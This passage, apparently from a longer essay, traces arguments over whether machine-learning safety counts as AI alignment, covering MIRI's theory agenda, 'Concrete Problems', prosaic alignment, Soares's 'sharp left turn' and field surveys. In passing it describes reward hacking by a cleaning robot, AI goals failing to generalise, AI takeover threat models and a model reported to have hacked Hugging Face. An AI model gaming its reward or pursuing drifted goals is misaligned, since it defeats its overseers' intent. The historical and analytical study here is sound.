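People's accounts also change as they look back. Ten weeks into his studies, Soares called reading *Model Theory* one of the hardest things he had ever done. In January, after the workshop, he wrote that learning MIRI's mathematics was "not as difficult as you might think". He may have been right both times, but someone deciding whether to begin would have learned different things from the two posts.

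After Turner became hopeful about Pope's ideas in 2022, he grew more pessimistic about older approaches to alignment, including his own work on limiting an AI's side effects. Yet he could not find any specific objection to them in what he had learned. He suspected that he had doubted them all along and could only admit it once he had something else to hope for. That same spring, he judged that he had stayed too long with comfortable, familiar problems.

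LessWrong readers have also given more attention to retrospectives than to reviews written during the reading. Turner's 2018 reviews of individual textbooks scored between 22 and 40 points in readers' votes, while his retrospective scored 334. But the reviews are better evidence of what he believed at the time, because he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out.

None of these people says they once thought machine-learning work was not alignment. Soares gives no opinion of that work when he describes his conversion, and Turner doesn't include dismissing machine learning among his many regrets about his doctorate. The closest account comes from someone who had read LessWrong for more than ten years and had thought that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were basically right and that AI was a long way off. After reading critics such as Turner and Pope, this reader changed their mind about whether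 the theories were true, concluding that theories without data are almost always wrong in many ways, but they don't mention having excluded anyone's work from alignment.

These accounts come from a handful of people, and others who worked at MIRI in those years, such as Demski and Taylor, may remember them quite differently. The lack of confessions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people can only confess to a view they have given up. Someone who read the textbooks and still believes that experiments on trained systems are not alignment would consider this a fact about the field rather than an effect of the reading. They would be most likely to mention it when arguing about somebody else's research.

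## The public argument over whether machine-learning safety is alignment

Since 2016, researchers have argued in public about whether work on trained systems gets at the alignment problem. Critics of machine-learning safety make three different claims, which readers often run together:

- *It is not alignment.* The work belongs to some other subject, such as ordinary engineering or making AI more capable.
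- *It misses the hard part.* The work is an attempt at alignment, but the central difficulty would remain even if it succeeded.
- *It is useful but not enough.* The work solves part of the problem, and somebody has to solve the rest in another way.

Only the claim that the work is not alignment matches what the route is supposed to have taught. The other two claims are judgements about whether the research will succeed, and someone can expect it to fail while still considering it alignment research.

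### "Concrete Problems" and its reception

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harm from poor design. The paper's announcement used a cleaning robot as its example. MIRI already knew several of the six authors. Amodei and Steinhardt had debated Yudkowsky in 2013, and Christiano had been at MIRI's first workshop.

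| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | Annoy people by asking for feedback too often |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits from a factory floor in an office, where they may not be safe |

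As an example of reward hacking, suppose the robot loses 10 points for every mess it can see and one point for every minute it works. Cleaning up a spill takes five minutes, and covering it takes one. Either way the robot ends up seeing no mess, so cleaning scores −5 and covering scores −1, and the robot covers the spill.

The smiling automata in Soares's guide are the same kind of failure with much more at stake. In both cases, the system is trained on a sign of what people want and produces the sign but not what they want. Distributional shift is close to the problem Yudkowsky warned about in 2013, that a guarantee about one barrel doesn't apply to draws from another. Someone who had followed MIRI's work would have recognised at least these two problems.

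People could have placed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) outside alignment because of how its authors described it, even if they had never read a logic textbook. Olah's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. It didn't use the word "alignment". The paper says there is no need to invoke "extreme scenarios". A blogger who had just read *Superintelligence* and two other books on long-term risk quoted that line in a 2021 post, also titled *Concrete problems in AI safety*, and took the paper to be about AI safety in the present, although the announcement had described the five problems as minor today and important for future systems.

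On LessWrong, the link post *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* drew only a few comments. One reader liked that the robot's failures were nothing like the *Terminator* films. Others argued about whether anyone could keep a superintelligent program in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. Nobody said that the paper was not about alignment. The thread was an obvious place to say so, but most people who see a link never comment.

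MIRI's staff welcomed "Concrete Problems" when they answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October. According to MIRI (2016), Soares thought the paper might mark the point at which AI researchers became comfortable voicing safety concerns in public. Rob Bensinger said MIRI was "really happy" with it and saw some overlap with MIRI's own goals. When a reader asked whose work on the control problem to follow, Malo said he was excited by the growing community of people working on alignment. His list included the people who wrote "Concrete Problems", and he did not treat machine-learning safety as a separate subject.

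Some people on the machine-learning side treated machine-learning safety and alignment as separate subjects. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, a LessWrong post about a meeting where most talks were on machine learning, reports a general belief there that long-term worries, such as whether humans could control AIs, were not serious. The speakers seemed to think the two subjects were separate, and a reader of the notes could have concluded the same.

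### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In July 2016 MIRI released its own research agenda on machine learning. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight research areas and asked how to keep the behaviour of learning systems in line with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent and autonomous. The two obstacles they concentrated on were choosing the right objective and designing a system that avoids harm even when its objective doesn't quite match what the designer intended. MIRI said in *New paper* (2016) that it would now spend about half its time on this agenda.

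*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk that summer, set out the plan's assumptions that future AI might be substantially similar to the machine learning of the day and that general AI might come soon. Yudkowsky had put his name to a plan for the possibility that people would build AI out of neural networks without understanding it, although eight years earlier he had mocked those who expected to do so.

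The agenda was still mostly theoretical. Taylor explained in October that MIRI asks questions of the form "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" It tries to answer them in principle, assuming unlimited computing power or extremely powerful learning systems. Her talk lists six potential problems, the first being actions that people find hard to evaluate. A reader could accept such questions as alignment without counting experiments on the neural networks of 2016 as alignment too.

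A questioner asked why MIRI was moving into machine learning when it claimed to look for research that others would neglect. Taylor answered that hardly anyone was working on these particular topics. She said it was especially worthwhile to prepare for general AI coming soon, because less safety research would get done in that case. She also found learning systems easy to think about because they are concrete, and hoped that good early papers would give other people something to build on. Her last reason, which bears most directly on the claim that such work is not alignment, was that she would have great difficulty thinking about alignment without thinking about how to train a system to do good things using feedback. She said alignment researchers should not ignore such a large part of the problem.

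Soares was less hopeful about existing methods. In a fundraising post that autumn, he wrote that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new approaches "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". In his view, only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems could be aligned, and machine-learning safety was not enough. He wanted researchers to steer AI towards different designs, and experiments on the usual ones might not do that.

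### Prosaic alignment

Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI, thought the usual designs deserved more attention. In 2016 he wrote "Prosaic AI alignment", a post about the possibility that people will build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* describes prosaic alignment as the assumption that existing techniques will be sufficient if scaled up far enough. Researchers who make this assumption can test their ideas on existing systems.

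AISafety.info gives four examples:

- *Debate*: two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them.
- *Imitation*: an AI learns to act as a person would.
- *Preference learning*: an AI works out what people want from evidence such as their choices between two results.
- *Iterated distillation and amplification*: a person works with several copies of an AI assistant, which lets them do harder tasks than one assistant could. A new assistant learns to imitate the team, and the process repeats.

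The assumption is conditional, so people could reject the research without denying that it was alignment. A method that works on current networks may not transfer to general AI if general AI needs a new idea, but it has a much better chance if only bigger networks are needed. Soares and Christiano disagreed about a slightly different question, which Soares described in October 2016 as how hard it would be to align AI without a correct theory of how the system does its abstract reasoning. He called this disagreement one of the main reasons they worked on different projects.

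Some LessWrong readers later used "prosaic alignment" for work on systems too weak to be dangerous. A defender of Christiano pointed out that Christiano expected current techniques to reach very high levels of capability, so he had been thinking about superintelligence all along.

### What Christiano meant by "alignment"

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gave the word a precise-sounding meaning that is narrower than most. An AI A is aligned with an operator H when

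"A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help a person, H. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because they believe H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. In philosophers' terms, Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, in which the assistant's aim is "whatever H wants". He rejected the *de re* reading, in which the assistant must aim at what H actually wants, which is oranges.

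The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, make a moral mistake, or accidentally build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano also excluded the question of what people ought to want, and methods of confining an AI securely, which don't change what it is trying to do. He thought many of the excluded problems were much less urgent and would probably need completely different techniques.

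He admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what a machine is "trying" to do, and researchers cannot simply infer this from its training objective. Natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, but people don't try to have as many children as possible. "What H wants" is even harder to pin down, and he counted that difficulty as part of the alignment problem.

Soares and Fallenstein had defined an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. If "reliably" includes making good decisions, several problems count as alignment under one definition but not the other.

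| Problem | "Reliably pursues beneficial goals" | "Trying to do what H wants" |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hides a mess to get a better score | Alignment | Alignment |
| A helpful robot doesn't know that wet mops and outlets are dangerous | Alignment | Outside |
| An AI cannot judge how likely an unproved statement is | Alignment | Outside |
| A well-meaning AI builds a successor with the wrong goals | Alignment | Outside |

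MIRI's best-known theorem addressed the problem about unproved statements, and the problem about successors is close to the Löbian obstacle. So the narrow definition, which came from the leading defender of machine-learning alignment, excludes more of MIRI's mathematics than of "Concrete Problems". A person could arrive at a narrow idea of alignment without learning it from MIRI's textbooks.

Christiano didn't think the difference was so large. In the discussion under the post, he argued that an AI trying to do what H wants has a beneficial goal, even if a false belief leads it to take a harmful step. He thought it unreasonable to require an AI to avoid every harmful step, because that would require perfect knowledge of the world.

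Christiano's choice of the word "alignment" came partly from MIRI. He had previously called the subject "the control problem", as Bostrom did. He recalled switching in 2017 after an email discussion with many people from MIRI, in which Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, getting an AI to do what its developers want. Christiano later suspected that he had misunderstood the suggestion. One critic complained that MIRI was already using the word more broadly, so if Christiano said he was optimistic about alignment, readers might think he meant the entire problem of getting good results from AI.

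Paul Christiano didn't insist on the word "alignment", as long as some term separated the problem he had defined from others such as "solving philosophy". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described his own idea of the alignment problem as slightly narrow. LessWrong writers were still linking to his definition in the summer of 2026, including in a post proposing tests for the OpenAI model that had hacked the company Hugging Face.

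### Soares and the "hard bits"

The best-known attack on current research was Soares's "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" (2022). He was most concerned with what he called the *sharp left turn*. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would suddenly start to work across a huge range of tasks, but its good behaviour would not carry over to them, and many of the properties that had kept it safe would then break.

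In Soares's explanation, each small adjustment during training might make a system a little more capable and a little better behaved. But he expected many of its later gains in ability to come from its own thinking and learning, much as modern people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. He argued that nothing in those gains would keep the system's goals aligned. He cited evolution as a precedent because it shaped humans to have children, yet they invented birth control.

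The post discussed a variety of research proposals to explain why Soares thought people were neglecting this problem. Its title expresses the claim that existing work misses the hard part, though the post also mentioned some proposals he found promising, or close to promising. Soares also criticized highly theoretical projects, so he was not siding with mathematics against machine learning. These included Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and Wentworth's research on abstractions, the simplified concepts that minds use to think about the world.

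Many of those whose work he had criticised replied in the comments on LessWrong. Christiano wrote that the productive approach was to work on the hardest difficulties anyone could describe concretely, and not to give up on a direction until it was fairly clear where it got stuck. Wentworth objected that this would automatically fail if the hard part was finding a concrete description. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular plans, not "mathematically exact". He said his group spent its days doing that and had not yet seen the sharp left turn keep coming up as the obstacle. Wentworth mostly accepted this.

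One of Christiano's colleagues added that Soares was criticising ELK for failing at something it was never meant to do. ELK was supposed to help people reward the right behaviour, which researchers call outer alignment. The sharp left turn mostly concerns inner alignment, which is whether the trained system takes on the goal that people rewarded.

Soares had put Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo into an imaginary conversation. Shah replied that his plans didn't deal with the sharp left turn because he thought it unlikely. He was trying to solve the problem in the situations he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and asked why Soares was so confident. These disagreements are about the future of AI, and both sides can have them while using "alignment" in the same sense.

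Other readers questioned the comparison with evolution. One pointed out that evolution affects people's goals only indirectly, by shaping how they learn and what they find rewarding. Each person then acquires values during a lifetime. On this view, researchers who want to predict what a trained AI will value should compare it with a growing child instead of a species.

The diamond problem came up again when Soares argued that an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds should be easier to build than one that puts two identical strawberries on a plate and does nothing else. His reasons were that diamond is a simpler concept and that the diamond AI would not have to accept correction. Yet he thought people had basically no idea how to build even the diamond AI. A commenter objected that it might not be easier to build than an AI that is superhumanly good at doing good,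 because the best way to give an AI a goal could depend on the process by which it learns human values, and that process might be no use for specifying diamonds.

The same commenter compared Soares to philosophers who discuss the "hard problem" of consciousness and are quick to tell scientists that their research isn't about it. The comparison shows how "this misses the hard part" can become "this isn't alignment" when somebody uses "alignment" to mean only the hard part. Soares didn't define the word that way, but his readers could easily have started to after reading an essay that criticised so many projects.

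### "Pragmatic AI Safety"

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for the opposite approach that year in a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety". They said many older approaches, centred on mathematics and theory, had made little progress, and that deep learning is hard to describe in the exact, universal terms that supporters of those approaches want. Machine-learning researchers, they argued, had a good record of solving technical problems about AI. These researchers break a distant goal into small test problems, measure the results and persuade anonymous reviewers. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to study honesty, aversion to power and many other topics in this way.

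They were also dissatisfied with much of the safety work at AI companies because it did not clearly separate making systems safer from making them more capable. Their test was to measure both. Suppose a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 40 to 46, a gain that usually accompanies a rise in general ability from 50 to 60. If ability has risen to 60 here too, the method may only have built a better model. If ability has stayed at 50, the method has improved safety separately. They wanted researchers to show results of the second kind and leave general progress to everyone else.

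This boundary excludes some machine-learning work, but not for any reason given in MIRI's reading list. Hendrycks and Woodside would have accepted an experiment on a trained network if it passed their test.

They described their programme as a complement to existing approaches. They also thought no technical work would be enough on its own, because preventing a catastrophe also takes better incentives, a good safety culture and sound rules. They and Soares could therefore agree that machine-learning safety is useful but insufficient, although Soares wanted different theory and they wanted better institutions.

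In the fifth post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside explained why papers on machine-learning safety can look unrelated to the dangers that worried MIRI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Steinhardt and two other colleagues, left out a full discussion of human extinction because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to one. The later post covered many of the same topics and explained how work on each might reduce the risk of extinction.

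### The argument since 2024

Wentworth was much gloomier about the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he published in 2024 and called a postmortem. He begins with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth had hoped that researchers would agree on their basic problems and methods and then progress much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead".

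The joke about the drunk looking for his keys implies that most researchers are looking for the right thing but will never find it, however carefully they search. Wentworth also called these researchers the field of alignment. His essay therefore belongs with the claim that their work misses the hard part, though it comes closer than Soares's to the claim that the work is not alignment.

An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as a rare example of research going in the right direction, replied that he shared some of Wentworth's concerns but found blanket dismissals silly. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, which separate a neural network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He also considered debate and other ways of supervising AI vitally important. He thought demonstrations of frightening behaviour were less interesting as science but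 had probably influenced policy more. He was uneasy that his conference was being drawn into what he saw as a culture war.

In another reply to *The Field of AI Alignment*, the writer blamed MIRI for part of the change. The writer thought that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations, but that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people decided all research of that kind was doomed. If so, MIRI helped drive people out of the theoretical work it had helped draw them into in 2014.

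In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) had already tried to get away from arguments over which research counts as alignment. He thought that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying these words to research confuses people. He suggested asking instead whether the research looks at what happens inside a system or only at how it behaves, and whether it is about rare, extreme failures or typical performance.

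Suppose a network gives safe answers in 9,990 of 10,000 tests. A researcher interested in typical performance might try to raise that to 9,995. One interested in the worst case would want to know whether an unusual input could make the network do something catastrophic, and one who studies its internals might look for the mechanism responsible. Ngo was more hopeful about the last two kinds of research. By this standard, both a theorem that covers every possible case and a careful study of one neural network can be valuable, so only some machine-learning safety research counts as alignment.

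Commenters tested classifying research by its purpose instead. One noted that many people who study the insides of neural networks mainly want to know how the networks work, and that many people in agent foundations mainly want to know how agency works. A strict rule about purpose might exclude both groups, but include a company's training of the world's most powerful model if the company did so to study alignment.

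In another post, Ngo blamed the field's troubles on outside pressure, bad incentives and reasoning errors. A critic thought this gave the early LessWrong community too much credit, because the community had planned for a small team, possibly with only one philosopher, to build a Friendly AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated his definition at the start of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", where he said he would discuss one version of the problem, the one for "full-blown superintelligences". No such system exists to experiment on, so under this definition every experiment on a current model and every theorem about an idealised agent is indirect evidence.

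MIRI's current position is harsher than the one it took in 2016. One reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, summarized its case as three arguments, each sufficient on its own. One is that no plan for alignment works even in theory, which treats the plans as failed attempts at alignment. Readers have disagreed about how broadly to interpret the book's warning about "current techniques". A better plan built on machine learning might still work if the phrase means only what the companies intend to do, but if it means any use of those techniques, the warning leaves very little room for machine-learning safety.

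An earlier critic of MIRI thought the burden of proof should fall on MIRI. The critic wrote that people who work on prosaic methods usually explain how their research could succeed and why it matters. If MIRI believes that all work so far is worthless and that studying real AIs can never solve the problem in time, the critic argued, it should have to show why.

### Who had come by the reading route

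| Person | View of machine-learning safety | Way into the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Not enough (2016); misses the hard part (2022) | The Sequences, then MIRI's textbooks |
| Yudkowsky | Worth an agenda of its own (2016); existing plans fail (2025) | Wrote the Sequences |
| Taylor | An essential part of thinking about alignment | Unclear; on MIRI's staff by her first listed workshop |
| Critch and LaVictoire | Co-wrote the machine-learning agenda | University; a MIRI mathematics workshop in 2013 |
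| Wentworth | Mostly misses the hard part | His own broad study of mathematics |
| Christiano | A central kind of alignment research | Already a mathematician; MIRI's first workshop |
| Amodei and Steinhardt | Worth doing | Steinhardt through machine learning, Amodei unclear; both met MIRI as sceptics |
| Hendrycks | The most promising technical approach | Moral philosophy at school, then machine learning |
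| Woodside | The same | Machine-learning engineering, then effective altruism |
| Ngo | Depends on the kind of research | Unclear |

People's positions in this argument loosely follow their backgrounds. Soares and Wentworth, who both learned a lot of mathematics for this work, are among the harshest critics. Hendrycks and Woodside defend the machine-learning methods they knew. Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* at school, took advice to go into AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, and trained as a machine-learning researcher. Woodside had already worked on machine learning at a start-up and at NASA when he first heard of AI safety.

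Teaching could explain that, but earlier convictions would explain it just as well. Soares accepted MIRI's conclusions before he started reading the textbooks, and Hendrycks chose his subject before he could have learned the field's habits of thought from his colleagues. The table also covers very few people, all unusually willing to argue in public.

Nobody in the table explicitly says that machine-learning safety is not alignment. That includes Soares, who spent almost 500 hours on textbooks from Helm's list. The closest statement is Nesov's 2010 remark, made long before most of these arguments, that predicting people's feelings contributed nothing to Friendly AI.

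Taylor, Critch and LaVictoire, all at MIRI, are exceptions to this pattern. Critch and LaVictoire had attended a workshop on logic and probability, and all three chose to spend most of their time on learning systems in 2016. Contact with MIRI's mathematics led them to work on machine learning, although they did so in MIRI's theoretical style.

Christiano is the clearest counterexample to the idea that mathematical talent and ties to MIRI were enough to make someone dismiss machine-learning safety. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, became a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, attended the 2012 workshop and co-wrote the paper on FairBot. Yet he took a doctorate in learning theory, went to OpenAI and ended up running its team on the alignment of language models, as Filan (2021) recounts in introducing a podcast interview with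 him.

In *AMA* (2021), Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to return to. Soares then criticised that work for missing the hard bits of alignment. A year later, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made the opposite complaint, that Christiano was trying to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs" when almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments.

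## What surveys, publication counts and other courses show

The few people who argued in public about what counts as alignment were unusually outspoken. Surveys reach hundreds of quieter people, and counts of staff and papers cover whole organisations. Nobody designed these surveys and counts to test the effects of reading lists, so they provide mostly indirect evidence.

### Who read LessWrong

Scott Alexander, a blogger well known on LessWrong, ran the site's 2014 survey, which 1,503 people answered in 27 days (*2014 Survey Results*). People who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and forums were also invited to take the 2016 survey, which drew 3,083 responses. Both surveys included a question about respondents' field of work.

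| Field of work | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical computing | 477 (31.7%) | 681 (30.5%) |
| Mathematics | 121 (8.1%) | 147 (6.6%) |
| Academic computing other than AI | 106 (7.1%) | 156 (7.0%) |
| Physics | 65 (4.3%) | 91 (4.1%) |
| AI | 42 (2.8%) | 79 (3.5%) |
| Philosophy | 36 (2.4%) | 54 (2.4%) |

The 2014 percentages are of all respondents, and the 2016 percentages are of the about 2,200 who named a field, so small differences between the years mean little. Mathematicians outnumbered people working in AI by almost three to one in 2014 and less than two to one in 2016. But programmers outnumbered mathematicians by almost four to one in 2014 and more than four and a half to one in 2016.

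Mathematicians were surely much more common on LessWrong than in the general population, but if MIRI had hired LessWrong readers at random, only about one recruit in twelve would have worked in mathematics. If the actual share was much higher, most of the selection happened after people had read the essays, through the textbooks, the workshops or MIRI's own invitations. MIRI's workshop records don't include people's training, so they can't be used to settle this.

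Occupation is also a crude measure of whether someone is mathematically minded. Soares, for example, would have counted as a programmer in 2013. In 2014, 395 respondents gave a score on the 1,600-point version of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and their average was 1,471. High scorers have more reason to report their results, and about three-quarters of respondents gave no score out of 1,600. Still, many readers who were not mathematicians could probably have managed the textbooks.

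In 2014, only 28.4% of LessWrong survey respondents said they had read all or almost all of the Sequences, and 7.1% had not known that they existed. About 60% said they had read the Harry Potter novel, and a quarter had found LessWrong through it, which supports Muehlhauser's view that it was a good recruiting tool.

Respondents rated MIRI's mission 3.90 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its effectiveness 3.23. People who agreed with the mission were somewhat more likely to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in his essays. The correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The write-up suggests that an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor underlies this and similar correlations, and invites someone who knows statistics to check.

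The essays may have taught people the whole set of opinions, or people who already held some of them may have enjoyed the essays. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking the same people again two years later would have helped, but the published results only compare one year's respondents with another's.

Another survey answer could explain a preference for theory even without the influence of reading lists. The median respondent in 2014 expected the singularity, roughly the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, in 2090. Someone who expected to wait 76 years had little reason to study the neural networks of 2014, whatever they thought alignment was.

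### What researchers considered promising

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company particularly interested in neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible participant, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

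The researchers rated research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. They ranked other work on trained systems next, such as preventing deception, followed by plans to have AI solve the alignment problem. They gave the lowest ratings to theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, one of the topics in Soares's guide. They also accurately predicted that other researchers would rank the directions in this order.

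AE Studio's survey respondents, recruited largely through LessWrong, where the Sequences were still available, preferred experiments on trained systems to theory. This suggests that reading LessWrong wasn't enough to make people dismiss machine-learning safety. But AE Studio didn't report which respondents had read the Sequences or any of MIRI's textbooks.

The sample is also weak evidence about the newcomers of 2014. About 40% of the researchers had been involved for two years or more, so most had arrived after the spring of 2022. More than half were under 30. The respondents who named their employers included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Future of Humanity Institute, but nobody at MIRI.

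The rating question can't show whether anyone excluded machine-learning safety from alignment, because AE Studio presented every direction as alignment research. A respondent could call interpretability unpromising but couldn't say that it belonged to another subject. AE Studio took the categories from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which lists as many active research programmes as its compilers could find. The compilers assigned each piece of work to a single group and admitted that even a list of links is "plenty subjective".

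AE Studio asked researchers whether they agreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable, and that alignment and improving AI's capabilities were mutually exclusive goals. They generally disagreed with both statements, but predicted that their colleagues would regard the two kinds of work as incompatible.

Much machine-learning safety research risks making systems more capable, and some people give this as a reason for leaving it out of alignment. In 2024, researchers thought their community drew this line more strictly than it did. This matters for the second claim because people who remember everyone around MIRI dismissing machine-learning work could have misjudged their colleagues in the same way, although no survey from 2014 exists to check.

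Respondents also overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence. If newcomers ten years earlier had the same impression, some capable people may have decided they weren't clever enough before opening a textbook, and Muehlhauser's talk of olympiad medals would have done little to reassure them.

AE Studio warned against concluding that everyone should abandon theory. It suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because progress in them is quick, measurable and prestigious. The researchers generally did not think current work was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

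*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts from the same period. Many of them thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer heard more opposition to such standard views than expected and found the field more divided than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to give percentages, but they are a reason to be cautious about any claim about what "the field" believed, in 2024 or earlier.

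### How many people work on each subject

The most detailed recent headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 67 active organisations in technical AI safety, with 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). Adding up the rows for each category gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
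| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other theory | 5 | 1% |
| Everything else | 68 | 11% |

The eight people in agent foundations work at three small organisations. MIRI is no longer one of them, because the table lists its technical research as closed in 2024 and lists MIRI separately as an advocacy organisation.

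In the comments, a reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI had six researchers at the end of that year. If both figures are right, MIRI had at least a fifth of the field, whereas about one person in 75 now works on agent foundations. The number of people working on agent foundations hardly changed, while hundreds of others joined the field to work on other things.

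This suggests most of the field's move towards machine learning did not require anyone to change their mind. About 60% of the 604 people work at organisations founded in 2022 or later. Someone who read MIRI's textbooks in 2014 and still believed in them would have ended up in a small minority.

The figures are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. The growth model also assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010. This brings the model's total for 2015 to about 50, which the author agreed was too high. Another commenter thought the count for 2025 might be too low by half or more, because earlier editions had repeatedly missed people.

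Each organisation also has only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, and a theorist at Google DeepMind would be under "miscellaneous". Timaeus is also under interpretability, although it uses singular learning theory, an advanced branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. The 1% is therefore a fair estimate for organisations devoted to agent foundations, but mathematicians make up more than 1% of the field.

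### What the literature includes

Publication counts depend on what is counted. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected the alignment literature and used a program to sort it. The program represented each text as a list of numbers that captures its content, then grouped texts with similar numbers. The researchers did not specify the topics in advance, and they named the five groups afterwards.

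*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives examples of work in several of the groups:

- *Agent alignment* is about systems trained to take complex actions, usually by reinforcement learning.
- *Alignment foundations* is about theory, including MIRI's agent foundations and mathematical studies of what training gives a system an incentive to do.
- *Tool alignment* is about systems that classify, predict or generate things. It includes machine-learning safety, interpretability and the alignment of language models.
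- *AI governance* is about laws, institutions and policy.
- *Value alignment* is about finding out what people prefer and stopping AI from acting against it.

The foundations group can't be compared directly with the eight people in the headcount, because it covers much more than MIRI's kind of mathematics and includes papers from many years, while the headcount covers only people working now.

This scheme includes machine-learning safety alongside agent foundations, which is evidence about the people who compiled the texts as much as about those who wrote them. Kirchner and colleagues extended a bibliography that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published in 2020, so the groups depend partly on what Riedel and Deibel considered relevant. The program could group the texts it was given, but it could not determine whether they all belonged to the same subject.

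*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, uses a map of science that groups papers by their citations. The researchers looked for groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning, and said these topics were not a complete list. A search based on them would be very unlikely to find a paper on Löb's theorem, so someone who saw only this study would think AI safety had always been a branch of machine learning.

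Textbook-style surveys have moved in the same direction. The technical chapters of *AI Alignment* (2023), a long review of the field, are mainly about learning from human feedback, keeping systems reliable when conditions change, and checking the results through tests and interpretability. It also discusses the boundaries of alignment, but has no chapter on decision theory or logic.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a recent map of the field, even reverses the boundary in the second claim. It sorts the work of about 115 organisations into 17 directions and four families. Interpretability, evaluations and robustness are under "Technical safety", while agent foundations is under "Foundations and strategy", with forecasting and broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects. In 2014, Soares presented MIRI's mathematics as the technical problem itself. A newcomer who relied on this map might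 conclude that the mathematics was background thinking and that the technical work was machine learning.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and risks to human survival have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared ways of deciding what it knows. They examine web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

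Ahmed and colleagues' argument fits a teaching effect and a selection effect equally well. Newcomers would meet the community's assumptions and its careers advice in the same places, but a forum also attracts people who already like what they find there. The work is less useful for explaining why members disagree about mathematics and machine learning, because Ahmed and colleagues wanted to explain what the whole community shares, particularly its moral convictions.

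### Newcomers who were given other reading

Around 2016, a newcomer could find a very different list at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell had just founded. Its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* has 14 categories, from logic and game theory to transparency and moral theory. Items have a priority from 1 (highest) to 5.

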